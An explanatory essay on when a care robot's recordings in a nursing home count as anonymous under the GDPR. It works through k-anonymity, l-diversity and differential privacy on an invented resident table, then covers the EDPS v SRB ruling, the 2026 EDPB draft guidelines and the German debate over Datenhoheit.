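Data protection authorities can supervise a care robot's recordings only while these are personal data. Once the nursing home has anonymised them, it can keep them indefinitely, sell them or train new software on them without a legal basis under the GDPR. The threshold for anonymity is therefore important, but recital 26 of the GDPR defines it by the means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify someone and gives no figure.

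In *Anonymity Assessment*, published in the Rutgers Computer & Technology Law Journal, Kolain, Grafenauer and Ebers (2022) proposed what they call a universal tool for measuring the anonymity of data sets under the GDPR, with a special focus on smart robotics. Ebers is a law professor and co-founder of the RAILS society, where Kolain is a board member. Grafenauer developed an assessment methodology that a consultancy later turned into a commercial product.

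The uncertainty they addressed remains. Hübner, Johne and colleagues (2026) report in *Was sind anonymisierte Daten?* ("What are anonymised data?") that medical researchers and the holders of patient data are often unsure what anonymisation means and how to achieve it. Some do not know whether deleting names and addresses is enough. According to *Practical and Ready-to-Use Methodology to Assess the re-identification Risk in Anonymized Datasets* (2025), health-sector rules tend to refer to well-known techniques or ask for a risk assessment without giving a precise method for carrying one out.

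A nursing home that wrongly believes its recordings are anonymous breaks the law every time it uses them. If it wrongly believes they are personal data, it may delete recordings that could have made later robots less likely to drop people.

### Why robots are a hard case

Using only lidar and no colour camera does not make a robot's recordings anonymous, though engineers sometimes hope it will, according to the law firm CMS's *Data protection and Physical AI*. Lidar measures distances with laser light and produces a cloud of points in space. These point clouds show the outline of a body and the way a person walks, which is often enough to identify someone when combined with place and time. The maps a robot draws to navigate can also be personal data.

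In a nursing home, place and time are especially revealing. The staff know who sleeps in which room, so a faceless figure that leaves room 118 at six every morning is hardly anonymous to them. Blurring the position would help protect the resident's identity, but a robot learning to steer around a bed needs exact positions.

### A worked example

Anonymity can partly be expressed in numbers. The invented example below uses standard measures from computer science rather than the scores of Kolain and colleagues. Its terms come from *Anonymization Procedures for Tabular Data* (Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues, 2023). A direct identifier, such as a name, identifies a person immediately. A quasi-identifier is a set of characteristics that may identify a person in combination. A sensitive attribute is a fact that nobody should be able to link to a person.

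Suppose a robot's log contains one row for each of six residents. The home has already deleted their names, and the letters are only to make the example easier to follow.

| Resident | Age | Room | Robot lifts at | Reason for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81 | 112 | 6:20 | Stroke |
| B | 84 | 115 | 6:40 | Hip fracture |
| C | 88 | 118 | 6:55 | Parkinson's disease |
| D | 91 | 204 | 7:10 | Dementia |
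| E | 93 | 207 | 7:35 | Dementia |
| F | 97 | 211 | 7:50 | Dementia |

Age, room and time form the quasi-identifier, and the reason for help is the sensitive attribute. Aufschläger and colleagues sort the rows into groups that share the same quasi-identifier. Here every row is its own group, so *k*, the size of the smallest group, is 1. A visitor who knows that a resident is 97 can find the right row at once.

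The home now replaces ages with decades, rooms with floors and times with full hours. Residents A, B and C then have the same entries in these columns (in their eighties, first floor, between six and seven), and D, E and F share another set. The smallest group has three members, so the table is "3-anonymous". A visitor who knows a resident's age, room and time has a one-in-three chance of picking the right row.

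The visitor looking for the 97-year-old can still be certain of the diagnosis without identifying the right row, because all three people in the second group have dementia. Computer scientists therefore also count how many different sensitive values each group contains, a measure known as *l*-diversity. The first group has three and the second has one.

The home could fix this by merging the groups, giving only "aged 80 to 99" and "between six and eight" and leaving out the floor number. Then *k* = 6, and the visitor can conclude only that the resident has a 3 in 6 chance of having dementia. But the home can no longer see that the second floor needs the robot after seven, which may be why it kept the log. Aufschläger and colleagues describe this conflict between privacy and usefulness as inherent in anonymisation.

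Even the merged table is safe only by itself. If resident A moves out and the home publishes an updated version a month later, the new table has five rows and still a respectable *k* = 5, but it no longer lists the stroke. Anyone who compares the two versions and knows who left can infer that this person needed help because of a stroke. A score calculated for either table alone would not reveal this risk.

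The result also depends on which columns the analyst treats as known to outsiders. If a visitor already knows resident C's diagnosis, the reason for help belongs to the quasi-identifier too, and *k* in the 3-anonymous table falls back to 1. No formula can determine which columns to include, so someone has to judge what relatives, carers or the robot's maker are likely to know, as recital 26 calls for. PANELFIT's *Reducing the identification potential of data*, guidance from a European research project, notes that the potential for identification also depends strongly on whether the data are open to motivated outsiders or protected by confidentiality.

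Real robot data are even harder to assess. Aufschläger and colleagues deal only with tables, leaving out unstructured data because its many dimensions create additional difficulties. A point cloud has no column for age, and nobody can list in advance every feature that might make a person's walk recognisable.

### Can anonymity be measured objectively?

The most serious objection to any such tool comes from AnoMed, a German research project on anonymity in medical applications. In a report for the project, the ULD, Schleswig-Holstein's data protection authority, states that no objective method for assessing anonymity exists. Anonymisation techniques make identification harder and less likely, but some risk always remains. Researchers can test the data by attacking it. A successful attack shows that identification is possible, but failed attacks don't rule it out, because a later one may still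 work.

The best reply is probably differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to published results. Suppose the home publishes how many residents the robot lifts before seven, with a little noise added. The technique guarantees that any one resident's data can change the probability of a given result by at most a factor of *e* to the power of ε, where ε is a number that the home chooses. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, and with ε = 3 it is about 20. This limit holds whatever the attacker knows, so in one sense it is an objective measure. But the GDPR does not say which ε is small enough, and noise that protects a published count is of little use for the data a robot needs to locate a bed.

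The objection therefore does not rule out measurement. Once the columns have been chosen, a value such as *k* = 3 is a fact about the table, and two analysts who make the same assumptions will get the same number. But they cannot calculate whether those assumptions are right or whether the number is good enough in law. A tool like that of Kolain and colleagues can meet the objection to the extent that it keeps these judgements visible instead of hiding them in a total score. Its procedure can then be called universal, though its result hardly can.

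The commercial version at least moves in this direction. TechGDPR's *Anonymity Assessment* describes a service that the consultancy says it developed from Grafenauer's methodology. The consultants identify the legal basis for the anonymisation, describe the procedure, test it against a realistic attacker and set a date for the next review. If the test shows too much risk, they adjust the technique and test again. The source is a sales page that gives neither a pass mark nor results from real cases, and the product may differ from the article's method. But the planned review implies that the assessment is not a final proof of anonymity, which is AnoMed's main point.

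Another AnoMed report, by the ULD, suggests a more modest aid, a taxonomy of the claims people make when they call data anonymous, with boxes for a data holder to tick. It shows readers which claims the holder is relying on, though not whether they are true, and lawmakers could use it to exclude weak kinds of argument. The ULD's example of an argument unlikely to last is that not enough additional information exists to identify anyone. In the robot example, that argument failed when the second table came out.

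### Anonymous for whom?

Since the EU Court of Justice's September 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, anyone who measures anonymity in the EU also has to specify for whom the data are anonymous. After Banco Popular failed, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that winds up failing banks, collected comments from the bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, which did not have the key linking codes to names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the SRB had not told the people concerned that their data would be shared with Deloitte.

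The Court held that pseudonymised data are not necessarily personal data for everyone. They remain personal for the SRB, which has the key, but may not be for Deloitte if the safeguards prevent it from finding out who wrote a comment, including by comparing the comments with other information. The SRB still had to name Deloitte as a recipient, because the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data and depends on whether that organisation can identify them.

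In the nursing home, then, the same file can have two legal statuses. If the home sends coded robot logs to the manufacturer and keeps the key, it still holds personal data and must tell the residents where the logs go. For the manufacturer, the logs may be anonymous, unless its technicians regularly visit the home and could recognise people from the room numbers. A single score for the file cannot represent both statuses, so an assessor would have to score it separately for each holder, assuming a different attacker and different background knowledge.

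The ruling also gives legal weight to the kind of argument the ULD distrusts. Whether the manufacturer can identify anyone depends on what additional information it can obtain, which may change with a single new contract or data leak. The Court's approach is sensible, because it would be odd to make a company answer requests from people it cannot recognise, but the approach makes regular reassessment much more important.

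### The European guidelines of 2026

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation on 7 July 2026 and opened them for public consultation (EDPB, 2026). They update a 2014 opinion by the Board's predecessor. Their central message, according to the Austrian law firm E+H, is that anonymity "is not an abstract property of a dataset". Another law firm, Freshfields, says the assessor has to consider how detailed and distinctive the data are, what current and foreseeable technology can do, what it would cost to obtain the missing information, and what legal barriers exist.

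The technical part uses three criteria for anonymity, which the robot example illustrates. First, nobody should be able to isolate an individual's record. The original table fails this test because every row is unique. Second, nobody should be able to link records about the same person, but the successive versions of the table make this possible. Third, the data should not allow inferences about an individual, but the 3-anonymous table reveals the diagnosis of everyone on the second floor.

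*A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026) explains that meeting all three criteria supports a finding of anonymity, while failing one calls for further analysis. The test for inferences is how much the data reveal about a person beyond a baseline. If people already know that about half the residents of such homes have dementia, the visitor learns almost nothing new from the merged table, which shows 3 in 6.

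The EU's Digital Markets Act obliges Google to share anonymised search data with competing search engines, and the European Commission has drawn up measures for anonymising the data. *Anonymous in Name Only* (2026) reports a test of these measures in which about 44 per cent of the search records were unique. Using simple attacks that could be automated, the researchers linked dozens of records and built detailed profiles of users and their movements. They concluded that the measures fail all three criteria.

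A unique record is not yet an identified person, and the researchers tracked down far fewer people than the 44 per cent with unique records. A company could reasonably argue that the percentage alone proves little, but it could not say that about the successful attacks, which required no specific target and little effort. Anyone designing an anonymity score should therefore require an attack test when the figure is high, without treating a low figure as a substitute for one.

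How much contracts can contribute to anonymity is still disputed. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test* notes that, under the guidelines, restricting access does not by itself make data anonymous. But according to SCL's *Cracking the Anonymisation Test*, a draft that the EDPB and the Commission prepared jointly for the Digital Markets Act seems to let a recipient's obligations affect which attackers the assessor has to consider. This matters to a small nursing home, which can more easily get a manufacturer to sign a promise not to identify anyone than hire someone to redesign its data.

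### The proposed new definition

In November 2025 the Commission proposed writing the relative view into the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Information would not be personal for an organisation that cannot identify the person with means it is reasonably likely to use, even if somebody else can. The Commission could also adopt implementing acts that set criteria for when pseudonymised data stop being personal for certain organisations.

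Such acts could supply an official threshold, which every anonymity score lacks. The EDPB and the EDPS oppose them. In a joint opinion that SCL quotes, they warn that the Commission would in effect be redefining the scope of data protection law, and they insist that only independent supervisory authorities, under the control of the courts, may apply the definition of personal data. Consumer groups are also sensitive to any change in that definition. At a webinar reported by InDiCo-Global (2026), Chiara Manfredini of the European Consumer Organisation called it the starting point of all protection.

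An official threshold set by the European Commission would give companies certainty, but it would become outdated. Until the Commission revised it, data holders could keep relying on it even though it no longer protected people's anonymity.

### Who should control the data?

Anonymisation ends the residents' rights under the GDPR, but somebody still has the data and can profit from them. German politicians often discuss this using the term *Datenhoheit*, or "authority over data". Martini, Kolain, Neumann, Rehorst and Wagner examined the term in a long article, *Datenhoheit: Annäherung an einen offenen Leitbegriff* ("approach to an open guiding concept"), published in 2021 in a supplement to the IT law journal MMR.

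German law gives no one the final say over data, though the term suggests that one person has it, because *Hoheit* means the sovereign power of a state. The law instead offers several weaker positions, which are easy to confuse.

The strongest claim to data would be ownership. Under the German Civil Code, an owner may generally do as they please with a thing and exclude everyone else from it, but only physical objects count as things. The nursing home can therefore own the robot and its hard drive, but not the information stored there. In 2017 the federal transport ministry wanted the law to treat data like things that belong to somebody. Supporters hope that clear property rights would create a market for data and let people share in the profits.

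One of the robot's recordings may contain a resident, a carer and a visiting daughter, and it is unclear which of them would own it. Ownership might not protect the resident either, because an owner can sell the data and usually cannot demand it back, whereas someone who consents to data processing under the GDPR can withdraw that consent at any time. Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body that advised the federal government, rejected data ownership in 2019. Martini was a member but Kolain was not, so the commission's view is not necessarily Kolain's.

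Informational self-determination is a different kind of right, which gives people a say in who collects and uses information about them. The Federal Constitutional Court developed it from human dignity and the general right of personality in a 1983 case about the national census. The Court stressed that nobody has absolute control over "their" data, because information about a person also reflects social reality. For example, a carer's note that a resident fell at night also describes the carer's work. The state may therefore restrict the right by a proportionate law that serves an overriding public interest.

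In practice, whoever runs the server often controls the data. If the robot sends its logs to the manufacturer's cloud, the manufacturer can read them and the home may not be able to, whatever legal rights each has. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets users of connected products demand access to the data those products generate and have it passed on to another company, such as an independent repair service. The manufacturer may use non-personal data from the product only under a contract with the user.

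The user, however, is normally whoever owns or rents the product, here the home. The residents, whose movements produced much of the data, have only the GDPR to rely on, and they lose its protection once the data are anonymous. Better anonymisation therefore gives the home and the manufacturer more complete control. That may be acceptable where nobody can be harmed as an individual, but a manufacturer could still use the data to develop a product that the residents' insurers later demand.

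Critics find terms like *Datenhoheit* too vague to be useful. Companies can use the same term to advertise a product as a contribution to self-determination or to promise customers extensive control over how their data are processed. Martini, Kolain and their co-authors accept this vagueness, calling the concept open in their subtitle and treating it as a guiding idea. That is reasonable for a political goal, since "freedom" and "security" are no more precise. But a judge who has to decide whether the home can demand the robot's logs from the manufacturer needs a statute that says who may see, copy, delete or sell which data.
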